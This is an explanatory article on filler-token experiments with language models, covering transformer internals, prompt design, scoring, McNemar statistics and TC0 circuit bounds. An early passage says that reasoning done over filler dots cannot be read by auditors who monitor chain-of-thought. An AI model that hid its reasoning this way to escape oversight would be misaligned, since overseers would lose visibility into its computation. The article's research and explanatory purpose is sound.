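# Filler-token experiments on off-the-shelf large language models

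## Filler tokens and how a language model computes an answer

A filler token is a piece of text between a question and a language model's answer that carries no information about the question, such as a dot or the next number in a count. Researchers insert filler tokens to test whether a model answers better when it has more text to process first.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) includes the question "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" in a prompt for testing large models with public weights. Silicon is element 14, so the answer is 76. A researcher can ask for it in three ways. With chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, perhaps "silicon has atomic number 14, and 14 plus 62 is 76". With an immediate answer, the instructions forbid explanation and the number comes straight after the question. With filler, the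 instructions also forbid explanation, but ten dots come between the question and the number. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) compares the same three protocols.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) define filler as a fixed sequence, such as dots, that is identical for every question and so cannot carry information about any particular problem. They grant that filler may still act as a cue about how to respond, so a better score after dots does not by itself prove that the model computed anything extra.

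Prompts of this kind usually contain few-shot examples, which are solved questions that show the model the format. The silicon prompt has five, each with its own row of dots. In one, the question is the age at which Søren Kierkegaard died plus 96, and the answer is 138.

Developers and auditors check models largely by reading what the models write, including their chain-of-thought. If a model can reason while writing filler tokens such as dots, nobody can read that reasoning in its output.

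### From text to a predicted token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the models that Brauer and colleagues studied, the vocabulary has about 129,000 entries. Each token in a text occupies one position. The model turns the token at each position into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes that vector through a stack of layers. DeepSeek V3, one of the models in the dot experiments, has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025).

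Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each takes the vector *x* as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

*x* ← *x* + *f*(*x*)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. A result from layer 10 is therefore still available to layer 40 at the same position, unless a layer in between removes it.

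After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again with the new token in the last position. This process repeats for each token in the answer.

### Attention and the KV cache

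Attention is the only route by which information travels between positions. Every position computes three smaller vectors from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position *i* should take from position *j*, the model multiplies the query at *i* with the key at *j*, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights:

weight of *j* for *i* = softmax(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

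Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Position *i* then receives a weighted sum of the values at the positions it attended to. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. DeepSeek V3 runs 128 of them per layer.

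A mask gives every later position a score of minus infinity, and so a weight of zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions, which means that filler dots can attend to the question only if they come after it. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred from this that filler at the start of a prompt should not improve performance. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from putting filler before the question on their tasks.

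Later positions cannot alter earlier ones, so a position's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The software stores them in the KV cache so that later positions can use them without recomputing them. *Moment-KV* (2026), a paper on shrinking this cache, describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass and stores the keys and values. It then generates one token at a time, adding each new token's key and value to the cache.

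The model processes dots that an experimenter inserts (prefilled filler) in the first phase. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the system does not need to sample the tokens of a prompt, since the request supplies them, but it must still compute their keys and values at every layer for later tokens to use. For example, the software ignores the model's prediction of what follows the third dot but stores that dot's keys and values in a cache. If the model writes the dots itself (self-generated filler), it processes them in the second phase, and their keys and values go into the same cache.

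### What a dot can hold

In the silicon plus 62 example, all ten dots enter the bottom of the network with the same vector, apart from information about their position. Attention in the first layer mixes in information from the question, and from then on the residual stream at a dot depends on "silicon" and "62" as well as on the dot. By layer 20, say, the vector at one of the dots might represent 14, silicon's atomic number, even though the text still shows only a dot. The key and value computed at that dot in layer 21 can then carry the 14. In the same layer, the position where the answer begins can attend to the dot and take the 14 into its own residual stream, which leaves the 40 layers above to add 62.

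The model could do the same work without the dots, but it would have fewer positions to do it in. Any step that needs both numbers can only happen at "62" or later, because earlier positions have no access to it. In the immediate-answer prompt, only a handful of positions follow "62" (the question mark, the word "Answer", a colon and some formatting), and ten dots add ten more.

Those ten positions give the model room for parallel computation but no additional serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Attention in a given layer uses what the layers below it have computed, so the finished state of one token never reaches the early layers of the next (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026, *The Temporal Residual*). Chain-of-thought does add serial computation. Once the model has written "14", the number enters the bottom of the network as an ordinary token and passes through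 all 61 layers.

When language models process ordinary text, they store information at tokens with no content of their own. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) examines how small GPT-2 and Pythia models judge whether a film review is positive. The models stored the sentiment of a passage at commas, full stops and names, and used it later. When the researchers erased the sentiment signal from the residual stream, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews. Erasing the signal only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. In *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), deleting commas, articles and other minor words from test questions lowered models' scores, even when the researchers deleted only words irrelevant to the question.

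Models vary a good deal in how much they rely on such tokens. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still performed well when every position in the later layers except the full stops and question marks was set to zero. In the same tests on Gemma and DeepSeek models, punctuation was enough in only a few layers.

A comma in a film review is also much more common in training data than ten dots between a chemistry question and a number, so models have had far more opportunity to learn a use for it. The punctuation studies therefore show that a contentless token can hold useful information, but not whether a model will store any in filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence on filler tokens. They took the cached keys and values of the dots from one question and put them into DeepSeek V3's run on another. The answer to the first question then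 rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, which shows that the answer position uses what the dots hold, at least in that model.

### Stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine all the computations above, so that the model assigns high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. They maximise the sum of log Pr(*x*ᵢ | *x*₀, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) over all positions *i*. This can train the model to store results at commas, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include doing so. Later predictions depend on the keys and values at earlier positions, so adjusting the weights to improve a prediction also changes how the model computes those keys and values.

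Instruction tuning continues training with the same objective on a much smaller set of instructions and good responses, and scores the model only on the response. According to Xiao and Zhu, the common understanding is that so little data is enough because the model picked up most of the relevant abilities in pretraining, and tuning activates them. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean prompting or training that brings out an ability a model may already have.

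In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to fit a model to human preferences and to train reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain-of-thought before they answer.

An off-the-shelf model is one that researchers use as its developer released it. They may change the prompt, for example by adding few-shot examples full of dots, but not the weights, so a model they fine-tune on dots no longer qualifies. Off-the-shelf models can still differ greatly in how they were trained. The model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had gone through pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brauer and colleagues mainly tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no reinforcement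 learning for chain-of-thought. They also tested Kimi K2.5, which did have it, and they had to insert an empty reasoning section before its answer to test it without visible reasoning.

"No training on filler" means none that the experimenters carried out or know of. Outsiders seldom know everything that went into a commercial model's training, and Baherwani and colleagues point out that developers have practical reasons to want good answers without visible reasoning, since short outputs are cheaper to serve.

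### Unable, or never trained to?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chain-of-thought with strings of dots, and accuracy did not rise on any of their eight tasks. In *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without chain-of-thought. It got 45% right when it answered immediately and 51% after filler that counted from 1 to 300, though Greenblatt had not trained the model to use filler. If dots do not help a model, it may be unable to compute over them, or its training may never have brought out that ability.

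Pfau and colleagues thought the early failures did not show whether transformers, the type of network described here, face a limit in principle. A model could be "unable" to use filler in several senses. Perhaps no setting of the weights would let a transformer of that size do the task with dots as filler, in which case no amount of training would help. Perhaps suitable weights exist but ordinary training does not find them, which Cai and colleagues suggest could happen because nothing in the usual fine-tuning requires a model to use filler. Or the released model may already have the ability, but the prompt fails to elicit it.

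An unchanged score fits all of these. It could also mean, as Pfau and colleagues mention, that the early tests used questions on which extra positions could not help.

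## How a filler-token experiment is set up and scored

Routine choices about the prompt, the sample and the scoring can also move accuracy by more than a typical filler gain, so they can keep a score flat, or raise it even when the filler does nothing.

### What to compare

The filler gain is a model's accuracy with filler minus its accuracy when it answers immediately, on the same questions. The two prompts should match in everything except the filler. Baherwani and colleagues use the same ten solved examples in both conditions. For the baseline, they remove the filler from the examples as well as the test question.

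Comparing filler with full chain-of-thought tests whether written reasoning helps through its content or only through its length. Lanham and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 by replacing the reasoning with dots. If accuracy falls with filler, the content mattered, but filler might still be more accurate than an immediate answer.

A tie between filler and chain-of-thought can also mislead. Sprague and colleagues (2025) found in *To CoT or Not to CoT* that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models do almost as well without chain-of-thought unless the question or the response contains an equals sign. On most of that exam, filler would nearly match chain-of-thought even if the model ignored the filler.

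For the mathematics tests in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025), the researchers added filler to prompts that already contained written reasoning. The scores therefore measure what filler adds to visible reasoning, which may differ from what it adds to an immediate answer.

Filler can only raise a model's score if the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models get over 90% of three-digit problems right without reasoning but cannot solve five-digit ones. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2 an easier version of their equation problems than DeepSeek V3 for the same reason, so the two models' gains on that task are not directly comparable. They also kept only facts that the model recalled in at least three of four attempts. Otherwise, a wrong answer to "silicon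 plus 62" might only mean that the model did not know silicon's atomic number.

Memorised answers are also a problem, because a model that remembers an answer gains little from extra positions. Greenblatt rejected three well-known sources of competition problems because Claude Opus 4.5 immediately got 80% to 90% of the problems right and did no worse on the harder ones.

### A complete prompt

The prompt below follows the layout that Brauer and colleagues used for the silicon question, with a reworded instruction and simpler examples.

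```
Give only the number, with no working. Ten dots come between each question and its answer.

Question: What is the atomic number of oxygen plus 38?
Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer: 46

Question: What is the atomic number of iron plus 45?
Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer: 71

Question: What is the atomic number of neon plus 71?
Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer: 81

Question: What is the atomic number of calcium plus 19?
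Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer: 39

Question: What is the atomic number of copper plus 54?
Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer: 83

Question: What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?
Filler: . . . . . . . . . .
Answer:
```

The model continues the text, and the researcher marks the answer correct if the model writes 76. For the immediate-answer version, the researcher deletes the six rows of dots and the sentence about them. With a chat model, the instruction usually goes into a system message, and each solved example becomes a user message followed by an assistant reply.

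If the no-filler prompt also omits the sentence about the dots, the two prompts differ in their instructions as well as in the filler. Greenblatt and Baherwani et al. both tested prompts that kept the filler but omitted that sentence, and Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed.

### Which filler, and how much

In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) looked for filler that was simple, unrelated to the question and easy to lengthen or shorten. Sachan tried counting, the alphabet, repeated ellipses and stock openings such as "Hmm", but dropped the last two after poor early results. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states and the repeated word "pause". Jang and colleagues used spaces, line breaks, tabs, full stops, dashes and the pad token, which software adds to make the texts in a batch equally long. The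 best filler differs from model to model, so an experiment that tests only one kind can miss a gain.

Pfau and colleagues also count repeating the question as filler. But a repeated question carries information about the question, and it helps in a way that dots cannot because the first words of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In a single copy, they can attend only to the text before them. Greenblatt therefore tested repeats as a separate condition.

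Filler lengths are easy to misread because papers don't always report them in tokens. Brauer and colleagues count the dots, numbers or letters they append, although in their models a dot is one token and a number such as "5" is two. Greenblatt's "300" means counting to 300. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens in every model they tested. Comparing 100 dots with a count to 100 would therefore give the counting condition about twice as many positions, and a researcher could mistake an effect of length for an effect of content. To avoid this, Baherwani and colleagues adjusted the number of words in each filler so that all fillers had roughly the same number of tokens in the model under test. Even an immediate answer has a few extra positions, because the formatting around it adds some filler-like tokens.

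An experiment can miss a gain by using too much filler or too little. Jang and colleagues tested 16 to 8,192 filler tokens. Beyond 1,024, accuracy on multiple-choice questions almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing achieves with four options. Greenblatt tried several lengths on six Anthropic models, then used the lengths that seemed best for them on a larger set of models. If another developer's model does best at a different length, this understates its gain.

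### Where the filler goes

Filler before the question cannot attend to the question, which makes it a good control. Baherwani and colleagues put a run of "pause" tokens either before or after the question and compared Opus 4.5's accuracy with its immediate answers:

| Task | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | +1.6 points | +8.9 points |
| Multi-step arithmetic | −1.6 points | +6.7 points |

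Both prompts contain the same filler. If "pause" worked only as a general cue to take care, it should have helped in either place.

Accuracy can also depend on whether the filler comes before or after the label "Answer:". Jang and colleagues tried both on mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped sharply when the filler came after the label. After a long row of spaces, the most likely next token may well be another space, while a number is more likely when the prompt ends with "Answer:". A model that had computed the right answer could therefore score poorly if the filler came after the label.

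### When the model writes the filler

Self-generated filler depends on the model following an instruction, and models often don't. Sachan found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 skipped numbers when asked to count to 20. When Baherwani and colleagues asked models to count as filler on arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning in about 60% of its outputs and Opus 4.6 in about 90%.

If a model reasons aloud when told to produce filler, researchers discard the output because it contains chain-of-thought. This can inflate the filler score, because models tend to reason aloud on harder problems, so the remaining outputs come disproportionately from easy ones. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, which the model gets right 80% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. Its immediate answers score 50%. Suppose also that filler has no effect, but that under the filler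 instruction the model reasons aloud on 100 of the easy questions and 400 of the hard ones. The researcher keeps 400 easy answers, of which 320 are right, and 100 hard ones, of which 20 are right. The filler score is then 340 out of 500, or 68%, and the 18-point gain comes entirely from discarding outputs.

Something similar happened with Opus 4.5. Its immediate answers to the arithmetic problems scored 45.8%. In the configuration where it reasoned in 61% of outputs, the outputs without reasoning scored 67.4%. Baherwani and colleagues then prefilled the answer label, which left no place for reasoning. Fewer than 1% of outputs contained reasoning after this change, and accuracy with filler was 57% to 58%. Nearly half of the apparent 22-point gain had come from discarding the outputs that contained reasoning.

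Researchers cannot prefill the reply when a company's API, the interface through which outside software uses a model, does not allow it, as was the case for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They can still put the filler in the user's message, as Greenblatt did, and end that message with "Answer:", but the model can begin its reply with an explanation anyway. Baherwani and colleagues report that counting filler raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic from 61.7% to 91.7%, and they flag the result for this reason. Their standard errors imply roughly 410 usable answers without filler and 80 with it, out of 1,000 questions. Because the two percentages describe different sets of questions, the 30-point difference is weak evidence that filler helps. Scoring both conditions only on questions with a usable answer in each would be fairer, though the result would apply only to those questions.

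A model that writes its own filler can also vary it. If it wrote 24 dots for some questions and 26 for others, the number of dots could carry information. Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler before solving equations, and kept only outputs in the exact format. Of 1,300 outputs, 21% skipped the dots, 7% had the wrong number and 1% reasoned in words. Accuracy among the 927 that followed the format was 28.7% without filler and 39.2% with 25 dots. Most of the rejected outputs had skipped the filler and few had reasoned, so it's less clear here whether discarding them raised or lowered the score.

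### Solved examples

Jang and colleagues tested models zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt. Sachan used three examples, Brauer and colleagues five, and Greenblatt ten. Each example in those three experiments also contained filler, which shows the model that the answer comes directly after the filler.

Without examples in the prompt, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to filler. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests without filler, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, got 0% of four-digit multiplications right zero-shot and 90.6% with ten examples. None of the 17 fillers raised the zero-shot score above zero. A researcher who ran only the zero-shot test would have found no gain from filler, but that test had little chance of detecting one.

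Examples in the prompt can change whether filler helps, even when the baseline is sound. At one of the lengths Baherwani and colleagues tried, only four of the 17 fillers improved the smaller Qwen3-235B's multiplication zero-shot, but all 17 did with two examples. The baseline needs the same number of examples as the filler condition, or the benefit of the examples will look like a benefit of filler.

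### Keeping reasoning out of the reply

An instruction and a prefilled "Answer:" are usually enough to stop a model that has no separate reasoning mode from writing out its reasoning before it answers. With a reasoning model, the researcher also has to close the section where the model writes its chain-of-thought, so Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 an empty one. Baherwani and colleagues turned off the reasoning setting on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies.

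That setting works differently across systems. According to the programmer Ronacher, the inference software DwarfStar inserts the marker that ends a reasoning section before the model writes anything, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS inserts nothing, so the model may or may not reason. He adds that models with their built-in reasoning disabled may put reasoning into a custom "think" tool when given one. If a filler prompt set off unseen reasoning more often than the baseline prompt did, the researcher would be measuring the benefit of chain-of-thought.

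The provider can affect scores in other ways. On the same problems, without filler, Baherwani and colleagues got 90.6% from Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines and 99.3% through OpenRouter. So both conditions of an experiment have to run on the same deployment.

### Right answers or probabilities

Most studies score accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. For multiple-choice questions, Jang and colleagues compared only the model's scores for the option letters and took the highest-scoring letter as its answer. This always produces an answer, even when the model would have written another dot.

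Accuracy is a coarse measure because an answer counts as wrong whether the model nearly chose the correct one or gave it no chance. Sachan therefore also measured the logarithm of the probability that GPT-3 models gave to the correct answer, expecting this measure to be less noisy. The APIs for the most capable models of the time did not provide these probabilities. GPT-3's API provided them for only the five most likely tokens, so Sachan left out tasks with more than five options.

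Accuracy and log-probability can disagree. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B got 70.3% of multiplications right when it answered immediately and 69.8% when it answered after digits of pi. But its average log-probability for the correct answer rose by 0.329, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.4. The measures can disagree because raising a probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the logarithm but almost never changes the answer, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.2 but can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A gain in log-probability therefore shows that filler affected the model's prediction, but not that it made the model more useful.

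Baherwani and colleagues also sampled each answer from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. A model that gives the right answer a 60% chance will then miss it in about 40% of runs, which adds noise to both conditions.

### How many questions

Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right with an immediate answer, and a researcher tests the filler condition on a separate sample of the same size. The standard error measures how far the difference between the two scores typically strays through luck in the draw of questions. With *n* questions in each sample, and about the same accuracy in both, it is:

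SE = √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

The standard error of the difference is 6.5 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.0 with 1,000. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 100 questions, the difference must therefore reach nearly 13 points. If filler truly adds 5 points, a 100-question study will detect the gain only about 12% of the time, so a null result is very little evidence against such a gain. With 1,000 questions, the threshold falls to 4 points, and the study will detect a 5-point gain about two-thirds of the time.

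Small studies also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 100 questions, a true gain of 5 points is statistically significant only if the measured gain is 13 points or more.

### Paired scoring and McNemar's test

Researchers can detect a difference much more reliably by asking the same questions in both conditions and comparing the answers one by one. Some questions are easy for a model and others too hard, with or without filler, and pairing removes this variation. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.2% to 51.0% on 907 problems. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large by luck alone, was 0.0000004 in Greenblatt's paired test and would have been about 0.013 if the scores had come from two separate samples.

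For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores every question on which the two conditions agree. Let *b* be the number of answers that filler turns from wrong to right, and *c* the number that it turns from right to wrong. If filler made no difference overall, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split departs from even:

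*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Brauer and colleagues used it on DeepSeek V3's answers to 1,500 questions that ask for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers. Counting filler turned 135 answers from wrong to right, with a p-value of about 0.0005. For that p-value, *c* must be about 83. Together with the model's 21.1% accuracy on immediate answers, this gives the approximate table:

| | Right after counting | Wrong after counting |
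|---|---|---|
| **Right immediately** | 234 | 83 |
| **Wrong immediately** | 135 | 1,048 |

In all, 218 answers changed, 135 from wrong to right and 83 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 52 answers, or 3.5 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, about 109 would be expected each way. The observed split gives *z* = (135 − 83) / √218 ≈ 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two separate samples of 1,500 questions with the same scores would have given a p-value of about 0.02. Each would have needed about 3,600 questions to match the precision of the paired test.

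The 3.5-point net gain measures filler's effect better than the 9% of answers that Brauer and colleagues stress it corrected. The 9% leaves out the 83 answers that went wrong, and almost any change to a prompt will flip some borderline answers in both directions. Running the immediate-answer prompt twice with slightly different wording would show how many flips to expect without filler.

Trying many fillers and reporting the best can produce a false positive, even with paired comparisons and a large sample. If 17 useless fillers each had an independent 5% chance of passing the test, at least one would pass 58% of the time. The real figure is different because all 17 share a baseline and a set of questions, but the risk remains. Baherwani and colleagues therefore give more weight to effects that recur across settings than to any single comparison. They describe their margins of error as 95%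 intervals, but the 1.4 points beside a score of 71.8% on 1,000 questions is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

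## What extra token positions let a transformer compute

Because filler adds room for parallel but not serial computation, it can help only with some kinds of question.

### Columns and layers

Let *h*(*i*, ℓ) be the residual stream at position *i* after layer ℓ. The model computes it from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones:

*h*(*i*, ℓ) = *F*ℓ(*h*(1, ℓ − 1), …, *h*(*i*, ℓ − 1))

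A transformer's computation forms a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A question of *n* tokens fills *n* × *L* cells in a model with *L* layers, and *m* filler tokens add another *m* × *L*. In DeepSeek V3, which has 61 layers, ten filler tokens add 610 cells.

Every step in the grid goes up one row, whether the information stays in its column or crosses to a later one. A dot that holds a result after layer 20 can pass it to another dot in layer 21, which can pass something new to a third dot in layer 22, but each move uses a layer. No route from the question to the answer contains more than *L* layers, however many dots it passes through. Sachan described filler in these terms in 2023, saying that more tokens make the computation larger, but its depth, the length of its longest chain, cannot exceed the number of layers.

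Chain-of-thought removes the cap because each written token depends on the top layer at one position and enters the bottom layer at the next. After 20 written tokens, a chain of dependent steps in DeepSeek V3 can run through 21 × 61 = 1,281 layers. The link from top to bottom is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 129,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream at a single position has 7,168 numbers. With a fixed number of dots, the link carries no information, because the next token is the same whatever the top layer computed.

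### A candidate divisor at every position

One of the solved examples in Sachan's prompts asks for the greatest common divisor of 128 and 352, which is 32. The usual method is Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder:

352 = 2 × 128 + 96
128 = 1 × 96 + 32
96 = 3 × 32 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is the answer. The computation is serial because the second division needs the 96 from the first, and the third needs the 32 from the second.

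Sachan describes a parallel method that a model could run over filler. An early layer assigns a candidate divisor to each filler position. A middle layer tests all the candidates at once, each at its own position, and a later layer picks the largest one that works. Six of the positions might hold the following:

| Candidate | 128 leaves | 352 leaves | Divides both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | yes |
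| 11 | 7 | 0 | no |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 64 | 0 | 32 | no |
| 128 | 0 | 96 | no |

One attention layer can make the final choice. If the attention score rises with the size of the candidate and is very low for candidates that failed, nearly all the weight goes to the position that holds 32.

The parallel method does far more computation than Euclid's algorithm, but its depth does not grow with the number of divisions. Euclid's algorithm takes 14 divisions to find the greatest common divisor of 987 and 610. If a model needed five layers for each division, it would need 70 layers, more than DeepSeek V3 has. Testing candidates in parallel would still take only the same three stages, but it would need up to 610 positions, so the number of available positions becomes the limit. Sachan's example prompt counts only to 10, and a model that tested only those numbers would answer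 8 for 128 and 352, when the correct answer is 32. To find 32, it would have to test several candidates at each position or choose its candidates more cleverly.

For tasks with no obvious parallel method, Sachan could only guess how filler might help. A model that adds numbers unreliably might repeat the addition at several filler positions and average out the errors. Sachan included this guess to show how surprising it would be if filler helped on a wide variety of tasks.

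### Circuits and TC0

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to find out which problems have parallel methods of this kind. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits have become the standard comparison because a transformer's resources, such as attention and numerical precision, correspond directly to a circuit's gate types, size and depth.

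The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with constant depth, polynomial size, and AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. Constant depth means the depth stays the same however long the input gets. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The same circuits without threshold gates define a smaller class, AC0.

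Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC0 but not in AC0. For the string 1011, four threshold gates check whether it has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. They output 1, 1, 1 and 0. Alternately adding and subtracting the outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. A longer string needs more gates but no more depth. A transformer can imitate a threshold gate with an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over all positions. The head returns the fraction of positions that hold a 1, and the feed-forward network compares that fraction with a threshold.

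Pfau and colleagues show that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens cannot solve anything outside TC0, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. They build on an earlier proof that such a circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, which means that the number of bits in each stored value grows only as fast as log *n*. (About 20 bits are enough to number a million positions.) Suppose the circuit for *N* tokens has at most *N*³ gates, and a question of *n* tokens is followed by *n*² dots. The total is then at most 2*n*² tokens, so the circuit has at most 8*n*⁶ gates. The circuit is much larger, but its size is still polynomial and its depth has not changed. The same argument works for any polynomial number of filler tokens.

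Researchers believe, but have not proved, that many simple-sounding problems lie outside TC0, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve these problems at every input length, with or without filler. By contrast, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites proofs that transformers with chain-of-thought can solve every problem in P, the class of problems solvable by an ordinary computer in polynomial time.

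These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but every question in a filler experiment has a fixed length. A 61-layer model may well be able to track five cups through six shuffles without writing out the steps. Membership of TC0 therefore indicates which kinds of task suit filler, but not whether a particular model could answer a particular test question.

### Enumerating nested quantifiers

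Within TC0, filler helps most clearly with problems that combine several quantifiers ("there exists" or "for all"). Pfau and colleagues use a problem called 3SUM, in which the task is to decide whether there exist three inputs in a list that sum to zero. In their version, each input is a short string of digits, and each place is added separately, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 has a solution because 10, 73 and 27 sum to zero in both places.

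A list of 100 inputs contains 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples. An attention layer compares positions in pairs, so the number of triples soon exceeds the number of comparisons it can make. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit. Without filler, a transformer's parallel work grows only with the square of the input length, while TC0 allows it to grow with any power of that length.

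Filler tokens let a transformer compute more by adding positions that can each handle one case. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a general construction for *k* variables that each pick one of *n* inputs. It uses *n*ᵏ filler positions, one for each combination of picks. With three variables and ten inputs, numbered 0 to 9, that takes 1,000 positions. Position 472 handles inputs 4, 7 and 2, and the model can compute these numbers from the position number using division and remainders.

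Each position then looks up its three inputs and checks whether they sum to zero. To check whether any third input completes the pair 4 and 7, position 472 attends equally to positions 470 to 479 and averages their results. An average above 1/20 means at least one of the ten checks succeeded. For a "for all" statement, the average would have to exceed 19/20. The next layer does the same for the second variable, and the one after that for the first. How much filler the model needs is therefore determined by the number of variables, and how many layers it needs by the depth of nesting.

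In a language model, position 472 cannot attend to positions 473 to 479 because they come later. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by adding a separate block of filler for each layer, so that each block can attend to all of the previous one.

For 3SUM, Pfau and colleagues describe a more efficient method that needs only one dot for each pair of inputs, or six dots for four inputs. The dot for 10 and 73 computes their sum, 83, and in the next layer checks the inputs for 27, the only string that brings 83 to zero. They also trained a small model on 3SUM, which learned to solve the problem with filler but not without it.

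### How much of the gain theorists have proved

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Pfau and colleagues had left this open. They had a construction for nested quantifiers, but were unsure whether standard position signals would let a model compute the remainders the construction requires. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the model has no separate position signal and derives each position from the mask that hides later tokens.

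The proof uses an idealised form of attention in which each head attends only to the positions with the highest score, and equally to any that tie. Ordinary softmax attention can approximate this at a given length, but the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. Svete and colleagues show that, with filler, softmax attention still reaches the same class if its sharpness can vary with the input length. Widening the residual stream doesn't change the class either, provided each position has enough bits to identify itself. But if the number of bits per value stays constant, the class shrinks to AC0, which excludes parity.

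London and Kanade prove that, at constant precision, transformers with filler can solve problems that transformers without it cannot. An exact description of transformers with filler does not establish this by itself, since transformers without filler might solve the same problems. A transformer without filler corresponds to a circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of *n*, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. With enough filler, the transformer can simulate those larger circuits. Some filler positions represent gates and others represent the wires between them, and two transformer layers reproduce one layer of the circuit. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on models that mix attention with recurrent layers, gives the same intuition that filler helps by enlarging the computation without adding parameters.

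London and Kanade's proof allows a different transformer for each input length, with no rule connecting them. If a single procedure has to generate them all, the proof covers only transformers of a fixed depth and needs more than a polynomial number of filler tokens. For logarithmic precision, they could not prove a gap because nobody has proved strong enough lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits. The claim that filler adds power within TC0 at this precision is therefore a well-supported conjecture.

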